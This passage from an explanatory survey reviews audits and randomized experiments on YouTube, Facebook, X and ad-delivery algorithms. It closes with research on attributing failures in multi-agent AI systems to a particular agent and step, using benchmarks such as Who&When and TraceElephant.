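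The list of channels also affects how alarming the 36% is. It includes QAnon and white identitarian channels, but also socialist channels, religious conservatives and the Intellectual Dark Web. Many viewers would disagree that all of these are problematic.

The larger problem is that the bots always followed the recommendations. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that their results show what would happen if users did the same, and that they have no data on what real users click. The audit measures what YouTube offers a passive viewer with a given history, but it does not show how much extremist viewing the recommender causes, because it includes no baseline in which people choose for themselves.

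### How the auditor's choices change the answer

Chandio and colleagues tested the method itself. They trained bots on 32 videos about subjects such as the flat earth, using either fringe videos or popular ones. Each bot then started from one of two videos, one obscure and one popular, and followed recommendations ten steps deep. They ran matching bots within seconds of each other so that changes on YouTube would affect them equally, and compared bots with identical settings to learn how much recommendations vary by chance.

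The table shows how much each choice changed the average number of views of the recommended videos, beyond the variation between identical bots.

| What the researchers changed | What they held fixed | Effect on average views |
|---|---|---|
| Training videos | Popular starting video | 0.84 million |
| Training videos | Obscure starting video | 1.82 million |
| Starting video | Popular training videos | 1.51 million |
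| Starting video | Fringe training videos | 2.87 million |

On average, changing the single starting video had a larger effect than changing all 32 training videos, about 2.2 million views compared with 1.3 million. Chandio and colleagues call this a recency bias. The gap was smaller when they compared the subjects of the recommended videos. They used only one starting video of each kind, so peculiarities of those two videos may explain part of the effect.

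The results also depended on how far the bots followed the recommendations. Recommendations beside the starting video averaged 13.7 million views, while those ten steps down averaged 6 million and came from a narrower range of channels. Auditors using the same bots could therefore correctly report that YouTube favors the mainstream if they stopped after one click, or that it leads people to niche videos if they went further.

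Other shortcuts made no detectable difference. Bots received much the same recommendations whether they watched 10% of each training video or more, and whether they logged in or relied on browser cookies. But these tests had only four sets of recommendations for each setting, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Other researchers, preparing a later experiment, found that recommendations for logged-in and logged-out bots differed in how closely they matched what the bots had watched.

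Audits also differ in which parts of YouTube they record. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit run from computers in Kyrgyzstan, separately collected recommendations from the homepage, search results, autoplay and sidebar. Most earlier audits covered fewer of these, and the homepage and sidebar respond differently to a viewer's history.

Chandio and colleagues think such choices could explain some of the contradictions between published audits. For example, Haroon and colleagues found that YouTube's algorithm leans right, while Ibrahim and colleagues found in the same year that it leans left. The two teams differed in how they chose starting videos, how much of each video their bots watched and how they tracked the bots' histories. Nobody has rerun both audits with the same settings, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

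### The amplification paradox

Bot studies and browsing records may contradict each other partly because bots follow the recommendations they are given. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) ask why extremist videos get so little of their audience from recommendations if following recommendations leads to them. Ribeiro had also led the study of YouTube commenters.

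A small simulation modeled 600 users and 600 videos on five topics, from far left to far right. The far-left and far-right topics had the fewest videos, and each appealed strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. The simulated recommender offered each user 20 videos at a time, favoring those that the ten most similar users had watched.

In the first simulation, users picked at random from what the recommender offered, as many audit bots do. Wherever they started, they saw more and more of the two extreme topics. For users who started with one far-right video, far-right videos rose from about 13% of recommendations to about 17% after 20 steps.

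In the second simulation, users were more likely to pick videos they valued highly. Those who started in the center rarely picked an extreme video, and the recommender then rarely offered one. On average, the recommender led users to watch less extreme content than they would have if they had picked from the whole catalog according to their own tastes, although the software was the same in both simulations.

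The model is not specific to politics. Ribeiro and colleagues note that harmless niche videos, such as those about Japanese carpentry, could follow the same pattern. They conclude that audits that don't model how people choose videos are of limited use for measuring radicalization.

*Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) found something similar in recorded user histories. It tested several recommenders on items with content warnings, such as for gore. Personalized recommenders amplified these items least, and usually recommended fewer of them than the user's own history contained. Recommending items at random or by popularity amplified them most. The test used stored data, however, so the users never saw the recommendations.

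The simulation is what Ribeiro and colleagues call an "existence proof". It shows that a recommender can lead bots that follow its suggestions toward extreme videos without driving what real people watch, but it doesn't show that YouTube's recommender does this. The researchers used one set of assumptions and fixed each user's tastes from the start, so the model cannot test Tufekci's suggestion that people come to want stronger material after watching it. Its baseline, in which users pick from the whole catalog, is also hard to match to anything on YouTube. Without recommendations, people would still rely on search, subscriptions and links from friends.

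### Counterfactual bots

The next step was to compare obedient bots with real people. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, a team led by Homa Hosseinmardi, who had also led the Nielsen panel study, used the viewing histories of panelists from October 2021 to December 2022. For each history, the experiment went as follows:

1. Four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos, in the order in which the real user had watched them. YouTube therefore had the same information about all four.
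2. One bot, the control, went on to watch the next 60 videos in the user's history.
3. The other three watched 60 videos chosen from their recommendations. One always opened the top video in the sidebar. Another picked at random from the first 30 in the sidebar, and the last picked at random from the first 15 on the homepage.
4. The researchers gave each video the partisan score of its channel. They subtracted a recommendation-following bot's score from the control's and called the difference the user's preference.

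Suppose the control's videos average 0.20 on the partisan scale, where higher means further right, and the top-of-sidebar bot's average 0.08. The preference is the difference, 0.12, and the researchers would conclude that the recommender moderated what this user saw. If the bot's average had been higher than the control's, they would have concluded that the recommender was pushing toward the extreme.

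The experiment covered 125 "focal users", each a stretch of 120 videos from one person's history. Heavy viewers of far-right channels accounted for about 1% of the available histories, so the researchers oversampled them, using 93 far-right histories and 32 centrist ones. They repeated most runs two or three times because YouTube does not give identical bots identical recommendations.

For centrist users, the four bots ended up watching similar material. For far-right users, the three bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than the control's. This gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers, and it was wider for homepage recommendations than for sidebar ones. It did not grow or shrink noticeably over the 60 videos, so the bots showed no sign of the gradual drift that Ribeiro and colleagues had simulated. Results were similar in a separate test with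 far-left users, and in another where the bots for the heaviest far-right viewers subscribed to the channels those viewers visited most.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested how long far-right viewing affects YouTube's recommendations. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right user's history and then switched to a centrist user's. Within about 30 more videos, the sidebar recommendations were indistinguishable from a centrist's. The homepage changed more slowly and still included a few far-right videos after 90. Watching 120 far-right videos first did not change how fast the sidebar adjusted, but it slowed the homepage further. The sidebar's quick adjustment fits Chandio and colleagues' finding about recent videos. But it helps only people who have already started watching something else.

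### The case for the design

The researchers argue that earlier methods could not compare what people would watch by following recommendations with what they would watch otherwise. Browsing panels record only what people watched, and audits record only where recommendations lead. If someone would have watched equally partisan videos while ignoring every recommendation, they say, it would be wrong to blame the recommender.

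Using real histories also avoids a weakness of Haroon and colleagues' audit, in which bots watched 100 political videos of one kind in a row, something few people do. The researchers who used real histories classified each user by the first 60 videos only, so they did not select people who were certain to keep watching far-right videos in the second half.

These advantages make the experiment good evidence on one part of Tufekci's claim. She described a viewer who lets YouTube choose and ends up with more extreme videos. In early 2023, when the bots ran, a passive viewer with a far-right history usually ended up with less extreme videos than the real person did.

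The publicity went further than the study. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School for Communication announced the study under the title *The YouTube Algorithm Isn't Radicalizing People*, and Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, called it "another blow" to the idea that algorithms are behind political dysfunction. To support those headlines, the study would have to show what people would have watched without the recommender.

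### What the subtraction leaves out

No bot in the experiment represents a person using YouTube without recommendations. The control copies the viewing of someone who saw recommendations as usual, and some of the 60 copied videos may have come from those recommendations. The other three bots get recommendations but have no preferences. So the experiment removes the user's choices and keeps the recommender, but the question is what users would choose to watch without it.

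In the invented example, the user scored 0.20 and the bot 0.08. If the same user would have scored 0.25 with no recommender, YouTube's recommendations made the viewing more moderate. If the user would have scored 0.05, the recommendations made it much more partisan. The calculated preference is 0.12 either way, so we cannot tell from it which is true.

The second possibility is an interaction effect. With a baseline score of 0, the user alone would account for 0.05 and the recommender alone for 0.08. The remaining 0.07 appears only when they act together. The subtraction has no separate term for this interaction, so it adds the whole 0.07 to the user's preference. This subtraction is the removal method from the earlier example of three systems, applied only to the user.

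Such an interaction could easily arise on YouTube. If 3 of the 30 videos in a sidebar are extremist and a viewer always opens one of those 3, a bot picking at random would do so only 10% of the time. Subtracting the bot's rate from the viewer's would attribute the other 90 percentage points to the viewer's preference, even if the viewer had never heard of the channels before YouTube listed them. Chen and colleagues' browser data suggest that viewers of extremist videos do choose selectively.

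Earlier recommendations may also have shaped the preference itself. All four bots began with 60 videos that a real person had watched under the influence of those recommendations, and the experiment treats any resulting taste as the person's own. Hosseinmardi told the Annenberg School that the gap was an "intrinsic preference" relative to what the algorithm recommends. "Intrinsic" is too strong, especially since the paper begins by describing a feedback loop between preferences and platform design.

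The researchers also acknowledge that their study describes YouTube only after the changes of 2019, and that nobody can recreate the earlier recommender to test it. Their result therefore does not contradict claims about 2016 or 2017. They list other limits: the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days, the panel covered only desktop computers, and scoring whole channels hides differences between a channel's videos.

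Liu and colleagues later came closer to the missing comparison by running an experiment that varied the recommendations while people continued to choose for themselves what to watch.

### Bots that make choices

Using language models is a cheaper way to give bots some preferences. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues ran 1,120 such bots on X (formerly Twitter) for 24 days after the November 2024 US presidential election. They wrote 14 personas from census data and a survey of political types. For each post, a language model playing the persona decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

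Each persona had 80 accounts. A quarter displayed the persona's usual profile, and the rest displayed a different age, gender or location. Since the same persona controlled all 80, any systematic difference in the posts they received would be X's response to the profile. Ordinary sock puppets cannot separate the effects of profile and behavior as cleanly, because researchers usually create a different "type" of user by making the bot behave differently.

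X's recommended feed contained more toxic, polarizing and right-leaning posts than its chronological feed of followed accounts. Left-leaning posts were not significantly more common, and right-leaning personas saw fewer of them. Changing the profile sometimes had an effect for individual personas, but in different directions, so the average effect was almost zero. The chronological feed is again an imperfect baseline, because the bots could follow authors they had found in the recommended feed.

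Morosini and colleagues argue that any bias in the language model cancels out when they compare accounts with the same persona. That protects the comparison between profiles, but the persona may still behave differently from the people it represents. If the model likes angry posts less often than a real conservative would, X's recommendations will be based on the wrong tastes. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable User Simulation for Search and Recommendation Systems*, warn that with most such simulators it is hard to determine why a simulated user made a choice, or whether the choice fits the intended profile.

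Researchers could use bots like these to estimate the missing comparison on YouTube by running the same persona with recommendations shown and with them hidden. The estimate would depend on how realistic the persona was. Because Morosini and colleagues keep each persona fixed, their bots cannot be radicalized. The bots could help measure what a recommender shows to people with given tastes, but not whether it changes those tastes.

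### Signals from other websites

Nearly all these audits treat YouTube as a closed system, using bots that have watched only YouTube videos. A person may also have read news on sites that carry Google's trackers. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* tests whether that reading affects what YouTube recommends.

The study's bots first watch one sports video, because YouTube's homepage stays empty until a visitor has watched something. Then, on each of five days, they visit 20 news articles and return to the homepage to record its recommendations. Some groups read partisan news, one reads articles that fact-checkers have labeled as misinformation, and a control group reads nothing. Half of the experiment uses Chrome with its default settings, which allow tracking. The other half uses Brave, which blocks trackers and so removes a connection between two systems while leaving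 both running.

In the first results, from 100 bots, recommendations in Chrome became very slightly more similar to known false claims after the bots read the articles. Similarity rose by 0.0134 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and it did not rise in Brave. A video can have a similar title or transcript without being false, since a video debunking a claim uses many of the same words. Chrome and Brave may also differ in other ways that affect recommendations.

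## Randomized experiments on people, feeds and ads

Browsing records reflect both what a platform recommends and what its users already like, and tests with bots can't show how a recommender changes people's tastes. An experiment on people can separate the recommender's effect from users' existing tastes if researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a system. Suppose they randomly assign 2,000 viewers to one of two recommenders. Each group will contain roughly the same number of people who already like extremist videos. If the groups then watch different things, and the difference is too large to be luck, the recommenders caused it. The experiment measures the average effect of one recommender compared with the other.

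### A copy of YouTube

Outside researchers cannot assign YouTube's users to a different recommender. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore built a site that looked like YouTube and stocked it with real YouTube videos and recommendations. They ran four experiments with a total of 8,883 Americans between 2021 and 2024. The first used videos about gun control, and the others used videos about the minimum wage.

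In the first three experiments, each participant began with a liberal or conservative video that the researchers had chosen. Participants who leaned left or right started with a video from their own side, and moderates could start with either. After each video, the site offered four more and the participant picked one, for up to five videos in total. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two recommenders. The slanted one offered three videos on the same side as the last video and one on the other side, while the balanced one offered two of each. Sessions averaged 23 minutes. Participants answered questions about the issue a week before their session and again right after it.

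The recommender clearly changed what people watched. Liberals with slanted recommendations chose 6 percentage points more liberal videos than liberals with balanced ones. Conservatives with slanted recommendations chose 12 points fewer liberal videos than conservatives with balanced ones, about the difference that random picking from each list would produce. Taste mattered less, as every group of liberals and conservatives watched only 4 to 5 points more of their own side's videos than if they had picked at random. This may understate the effect of taste, because a separate test showed that people had trouble judging some videos' politics from the thumbnail, especially liberal videos about gun control.

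The slanted recommender barely changed people's policy opinions. It had a detectable effect in only two cases, both in the third experiment. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), it moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05. The samples were large enough to detect average effects of 0.02 to 0.04, so the lack of other detectable effects suggests that any others were small. In the fourth experiment, participants watched fixed sequences of videos instead of choosing what to watch. Sequences that grew more extreme had no more effect on opinions than sequences that stayed at one level.

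Liu and colleagues answer the objection that 23 minutes is too short by comparing their design with other research on persuasion. They reviewed a decade of similar experiments in the journal that published theirs and found a median exposure of 101 seconds. Many such experiments do find effects. But Tufekci's theory is about habits that build up over months, and Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from long exposure, on a small and vulnerable group, or from YouTube's recommender before 2019.

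The researchers avoided white nationalism and vaccine skepticism for ethical reasons, so the experiment leaves out the kind of video that the dispute over YouTube is mainly about. Its recommendations also did not depend on a viewer's earlier history. Everyone in the first three experiments had a recommender, so the results measure the effect of adding slant but not the effect of having recommendations at all.

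### Pushing YouTube toward news

In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) changed what the real YouTube recommended. They recruited 2,142 frequent users, who kept a browser extension installed for four weeks. For about a third of them, the extension played news videos in a hidden tab every ten minutes during the second and third weeks, so that YouTube would treat them as news viewers. Another third saw a banner about the benefits of news. The rest used YouTube as usual.

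The analysis covers the 1,188 people who watched enough videos. In the group whose recommendations the extension altered, news rose from 4.5% to 18.7% of the videos watched. It stayed near 4% in the other two groups, and the banner had no detectable effect. Because people were assigned to groups at random, differences in taste cannot explain the result. These viewers would watch more news if YouTube recommended it, although their ordinary viewing alone would have made them look uninterested.

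But the recommendations may not explain all of the increase. In the fourth week, after the extension had stopped playing videos, news still made up 19% of recommendations but only 8.7% of what people watched. The extra news had no detectable effect on polarization, political participation or the accuracy of people's beliefs, and viewing of extremist and conspiracy channels did not change.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

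The largest experiments on live feeds needed a platform's help. Researchers inside Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began a partnership with two academics to study the 2020 US election (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*). In one experiment, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed for three months and left others with the usual algorithm (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023).

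People with chronological feeds saw more political content and more untrustworthy content on both platforms. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends. According to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*, the researchers had predicted that a chronological feed would reduce polarization but found no significant change in it or in other key attitudes. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) showed some of 23,377 Facebook users fewer posts from sources that shared their politics, and this also had no measurable effect on polarization.

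Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower with Facebook's algorithm than with the chronological feed. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that the algorithm had changed partway through the experiment. Around the election, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that such sources' share of news views fell by about 24%. They think the emergency measures may account for a considerable part of the difference that Guess and colleagues found.

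If the untrustworthy share in the chronological feed is set at 100, the share in the algorithmic feed was 59. If the emergency measures had lowered the algorithmic feed's share by 24% throughout, the ordinary algorithm would have produced about 78, which is still below 100 but much closer to it. This rough calculation treats two different measures of "untrustworthy" as equivalent and ignores the experiment's first six weeks, which came before the election. In the other direction, a surge in false stories about the election may have hidden part of the drop.

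Random assignment still allows a fair comparison between the two feeds that participants actually had. It does not show how a chronological feed compares with the algorithm Facebook uses in an ordinary month, and the finding about attitudes has the same limit. Bagchi and colleagues point out that the academics registered their plans in advance, but that platforms have no duty to register changes to their algorithms.

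### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Later teams worked on X without the company's cooperation. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; published in *Science* under another title in 2025). A language model picked out political posts hostile to the other party or to democratic rules. The extension moved these posts down for some participants, added more of them for others, and left the feeds of two control groups unchanged.

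After a week, participants who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale than their control group, and those who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to about three years of the long-term trend in American partisan hostility. The estimates are imprecise, and the first could plausibly be anything from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The experiment shows that changing how many hostile posts people see affects their feelings toward the other party, but it does not compare X's algorithm with a feed that has no algorithm.

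Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues made that comparison in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to use it for seven weeks. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effects of starting to use the algorithm as well as stopping. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. A shift of 0.12 would move a person from the middle of the group past about 5% of the others.

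| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to changes in whom people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts from conservative activists, and some users began to follow them, so the activists' posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. The chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. An investigator who only tested removing the algorithm would have found almost no political effect and might have assigned it no responsibility, although adding it had changed people's views. The same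 problem arises with the YouTube subscriptions of people who watch extremist channels.

This may also be why the chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram did not change attitudes, since the algorithm had had years to influence whom people followed. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it on Facebook by turning the algorithm on for people who had never used it. The asymmetry on X is less certain than the two effects, because participants had chosen their original feed. Those who had picked the chronological feed were older and better educated. Adjusting for such traits did not change the results, but the groups may have differed in unmeasured ways.

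We cannot tell from the effect whether X intended it. In comments collected in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi interprets the shift as a by-product of an algorithm that promotes whatever holds attention, which at that time happened to be conservative content.

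### Advertiser and platform

Online advertising shows how to split a result between two parties. The advertiser decides who is eligible to see an ad, and the platform decides which of those people see it. Suppose women are half the population, an advertiser limits a job ad to a group that is 45% women, and the people who see it are 35% women. The advertiser's targeting accounts for 5 points of the 15-point shortfall, and the platform's delivery accounts for the other 10. The parts add up because delivery follows targeting, and the eligible group is a natural baseline for delivery.

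Auditors isolate the effect of ad delivery by buying two ads at the same time, with the same budget and eligible audience but different content, and comparing who sees them. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) credits this design to Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, who used it to show that a platform can skew an ad's audience by gender and race even when the advertiser's settings are neutral. In one case, over 80% of the people Facebook showed bodybuilding ads to were men, according to *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026).

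The platform's part of the skew is harder to break down. Corpus and Koenecke list three main causes: the platform's predictions of who will find an ad relevant, competition from other advertisers, and real differences in how often groups respond. In a study of ads for careers in science and technology, Lambrecht and Tucker found that more men than women saw the ads because women were more expensive to reach. Other advertisers had bid up the price of showing ads to women, so they contributed to a skew that an auditor would assign to the platform.

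The advertiser's choice of content also contributes to the difference in audience between the two ads in a pair. That difference arises only if the ads have different content and the platform uses content to decide who sees them. It is therefore an interaction effect, and assigning all of it to the platform is a judgment about who ought to have prevented it.

US authorities made a judgment of that kind in a 2022 settlement with Meta over housing ads. Meta agreed to keep a measure called variance low:

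variance = ½ × sum over groups of |eligible share − delivered share|

A group's eligible share is its share of all the ad views that eligible people received on Meta in the previous 30 days. If men and women each have an eligible share of 50%, but men receive 40% of an ad's views and women receive 60%, the variance is 10%. Meta must keep the variance by gender below 10% for 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 views. To comply, it built software that adjusts the bids Meta makes on an advertiser's behalf.

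Imana and colleagues ran the first independent test of that software by placing the same ads with and without it. The software reduced variance, but the ads reached fewer different people for the same money, so advertisers bore the cost of correcting the skew. When the researchers instead split an ad's budget into separate campaigns for each group, they reached more people in every group at a lower cost than with Meta's method.

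Corpus and Koenecke used a similar method with a state agency that advertised small-business support on Google Search. The agency's ads had gone disproportionately to users whom Google labeled male. Google cannot infer the gender of some users, and a simple split between men and women would have excluded them. The researchers included these users, which reduced the skew at a lower cost than the simple split. In both cases, the advertiser could correct a skew that the platform's delivery had introduced, so the party best able to fix a problem was not necessarily the one that had caused it.

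### Four groups for two systems

In an ad audit, one party can control its own part and observe the other's. To study two systems that act on the same person, such as a video recommender and a social feed, researchers would need a factorial design with four randomly assigned groups of people, one for each combination of the systems being on or off. The invented figures below show how many people per 1,000 watch extremist channels.

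| | Feed on | Feed off |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender on | 60 | 40 |
| Recommender off | 30 | 10 |

Suppose the video company runs its own experiment while everyone keeps using the feed. It compares 60 with 30 and reports an effect of 30. The feed's owner compares 60 with 40 and reports 20. These effects sum to 50, which equals the difference between having both systems (60) and having neither (10), so there is no interaction effect. If the bottom-right figure, for neither system, were 25 instead, both companies would report the same results, but the joint effect would be 35 and the interaction effect would be 60 − 40 − 30 + 25 = 15. Telling these cases apart requires a group that has neither system.

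In Yu and colleagues' news experiment, no participant received both the altered recommendations and the banner, so we do not know whether the banner would have worked better if YouTube had also recommended more news.

Liu and colleagues' experiment on moderates covers all four combinations of starting video (liberal or conservative) and recommender (slanted or balanced). With slanted recommendations, moderates who started with a conservative video later chose far fewer liberal videos than those who started with a liberal one. With balanced recommendations, the starting video made no difference to later choices. If we imagine that a search engine had supplied the first video, the experiment shows how a second system can determine whether the first one's choice matters. The researchers had, however, designed the slanted recommender to take its direction from the last video watched, so they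 built in the starting video's influence.

Opinions followed a similar pattern. The starting video had a small effect under slanted recommendations, and the researchers detected no effect under balanced ones. This is weaker evidence of an interaction, because the difference between a significant result and an insignificant one may not itself be significant.

Factorial experiments also need many people. With equal groups, the margin of error for an interaction effect is twice as wide as for either system's average effect, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes four times as many participants. Four systems would require 16 groups to test every on/off combination.

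When two systems belong to different companies, each company can switch off only its own. To test all four combinations of the systems being on or off, both companies would have to recognize the same person, coordinate which group that person is in and combine their records. That raises privacy problems and would show each company how its competitor's product performs. Neither company has much reason to volunteer, since the result might increase its share of the responsibility.

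Researchers can use a browser extension to change people's feeds partly without the companies' help. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) did this on Facebook, X and Reddit for 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US election. They tested five changes, such as moving constructive posts up or adding reliable news. On average, these reduced polarization by 0.03 standard deviations, including a fall of 1.5 degrees in the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other one. But each participant received the same treatment on all three platforms at once, so we cannot tell how much of the effect came from any one platform, or whether the platforms interacted.

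The same extension could have assigned each platform separately, giving eight combinations, but the sample would probably have been too small. The average effect was only just detectable with 9,386 people, and by the rule above, detecting an interaction of the same size would have taken almost 40,000. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, while people do most of their social media browsing on phones.

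Another difficulty is that recommenders learn during an experiment. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that showed randomly chosen users clips of celebrities telling them to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75%. The researchers attribute the rise to the recommender learning that some viewers liked celebrity videos and showing them more, even after the campaign had ended. If two companies' systems both learn from the same person, switching one off also changes what the other learns, so a system that is "on" may behave differently in different cells of the table.

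### Averages and individual cases

A null result for the average effect does not rule out harm to a particular user, though a platform's lawyers could cite it to argue that there was none. Suppose slanted recommendations moved 1 person in 100 halfway across Liu and colleagues' opinion scale and had no effect on anyone else. The average would change by 0.005, a quarter of the smallest effect that their experiments could reliably detect. Yet 1% of the 2.1 billion people who log in to YouTube each month is 21 million. Samples also include few of the people most at risk. If heavy viewers of extremist channels are 0.6% of participants, as in Chen and colleagues' panel, an experiment with 2,500 people would include about 15 of them.

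Opposite effects can also cancel out. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, slanted recommendations lengthened sessions by 7.3 minutes for one group of moderates and shortened them by 4.9 minutes for another. Overdetermination can hide an effect too, because someone whose Facebook feed became chronological in 2020 could still see the same stories on Twitter or television.

These experiments miss effects that reach both groups. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) notes that a ranking algorithm may change what people post. If politicians write angrier posts because an algorithm rewards them, those posts also appear in the chronological feeds of people who follow them. An experiment that changes a few thousand feeds doesn't change the politicians' incentives.

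A positive average effect also does not show whether the algorithm changed a particular user's view. Among the users whom Gauthier and colleagues moved to X's algorithmic feed, 40.9% had a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33.4% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. If the algorithm never prevented a negative view, it caused 7.5 of every 40.9 negative views, or about 18%. If it did prevent some, it must have caused more to produce the same average, and the share could be as high as 100%. The experiment cannot narrow that range or identify which of those users would have thought otherwise without the algorithm.

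## Tests of who is at fault in teams of AI agents

Individual cases are easier to study in teams of AI agents than in feeds and ads. The agents work through messages, files and calls to software tools, all of which the team's operator can log. The operator can also restart a failed run from any step with one message changed, whereas nobody can rerun six months of a viewer's life with one recommendation removed.

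However, language models choose their words partly at random, so a rerun can end differently even when nothing has been changed. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) reran attempts by teams of AI assistants to arrange group orders and bookings, each of which had failed to honor one person's request. With nothing changed, 45.5% of the reruns using Claude Opus 5 honored it. An investigator who corrected one step and then saw one success could easily have seen the same success without the correction. Measuring what a step contributed takes many reruns with the correction and many without it.

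### The step that would have changed the result

Failure attribution means identifying which agent, and which step, caused a group of AI agents to fail. The usual target is the decisive error, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) defined in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Under this definition, the agent that took that step is at fault.

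In an invented example, four agents prepare a report on a town, and the report gives the wrong population.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks the researcher for the town's population |
| 2 | Researcher | Reports 48,000, although its source gives 84,000 |
| 3 | Checker | Approves the figure without opening the source, although its job is to compare the two |
| 4 | Writer | Puts 48,000 in the report |

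Correcting step 2 would have saved the report. So would correcting step 3, because the checker would have sent the figure back. Step 2 comes first, so under Zhang and colleagues' definition the researcher is at fault.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. The team could still recover after step 2, since the checker's job was to catch such errors. It could no longer recover once the checker approved the figure, so the checker is at fault under this test. If the team had no checker, the researcher would be at fault, even though its own actions would be the same.

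Chen and colleagues count a failure as inevitable once every feasible continuation of the run ends in failure. Taken literally, this definition would place many failures at the last step, because a writer agent working at the end might still have noticed a wrong figure. They avoid this by asking which agent's role included checking the figure. The rule is sensible for someone repairing a team, but it makes a finding about causes depend partly on a judgment about duties, as Halpern's ranking of normal and abnormal situations does.

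### How often automated methods are right

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed runs. People designed the teams in 58 of the logs, which average about 52 steps. Software assembled a team for each task in the other 126, which average about 9 steps. Most tasks were questions that required searching the web and combining what the agents found. For each log, experts agreed on one agent and one step that were at fault.

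Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find the same agent and step. The models were better at naming the agent when they read the whole log at once, and better at naming the step when they read the log step by step. Neither approach was reliable. On the long logs, models that read everything at once identified the right agent 48% of the time but the right step only 5% of the time, barely better than the 4% expected from guessing. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) reported these figures in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, where they compared the original methods with seven others, including their own.

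Their own method works backward from the wrong answer:

1. A language model works out from the task what a correct answer would have to satisfy.
2. It traces which earlier steps supplied the information in the final answer, and marks where an error entered, spread or was corrected.
3. It looks separately for loops in which agents keep repeating an action without making progress.
4. It shortlists up to four errors and judges whether repairing each one would have prevented the failure.

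The last step relies on a language model's judgment of what would have happened, not on an actual rerun. The method still correctly identified the step at fault in 32.8% of the long logs and 50% of the short ones. On the long logs, it beat the best earlier method by 3.45 percentage points, or two logs out of 58.

*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also traces how errors spread, but it gives the model the correct answer to the task. With it, the best result was 53.2% on the short logs and 24.1% on the long ones. An investigator often won't have the correct answer, especially if the agents were doing something nobody had done before.

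Chen and colleagues measured how much different kinds of information help identify the agent and step at fault. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, records agents' inputs and outputs for 220 failed runs of three systems, along with each system's design, and lets investigators rerun them. Their automated investigator named the right step 17% of the time with only the agents' outputs, 30.3% with the full record, and 33.3% with reruns. Its accuracy in naming the agent rose less, from 54% to 65.9% and then 66.7%. When it had the full record but not the correct answer to the task, its accuracy was 26.1% for steps and 59.1% for agents.

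An agent's inputs matter because a wrong answer can look the same whether the agent reasoned badly or received bad information. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When logs, a developer could not reliably assign responsibility for the failure from the outputs alone.

Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One, one of the systems tested, in which a central agent plans the work and directs a fixed team. The automated investigator located 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. A bad plan may cause no visible problems until much later, when another agent fails to carry it out.

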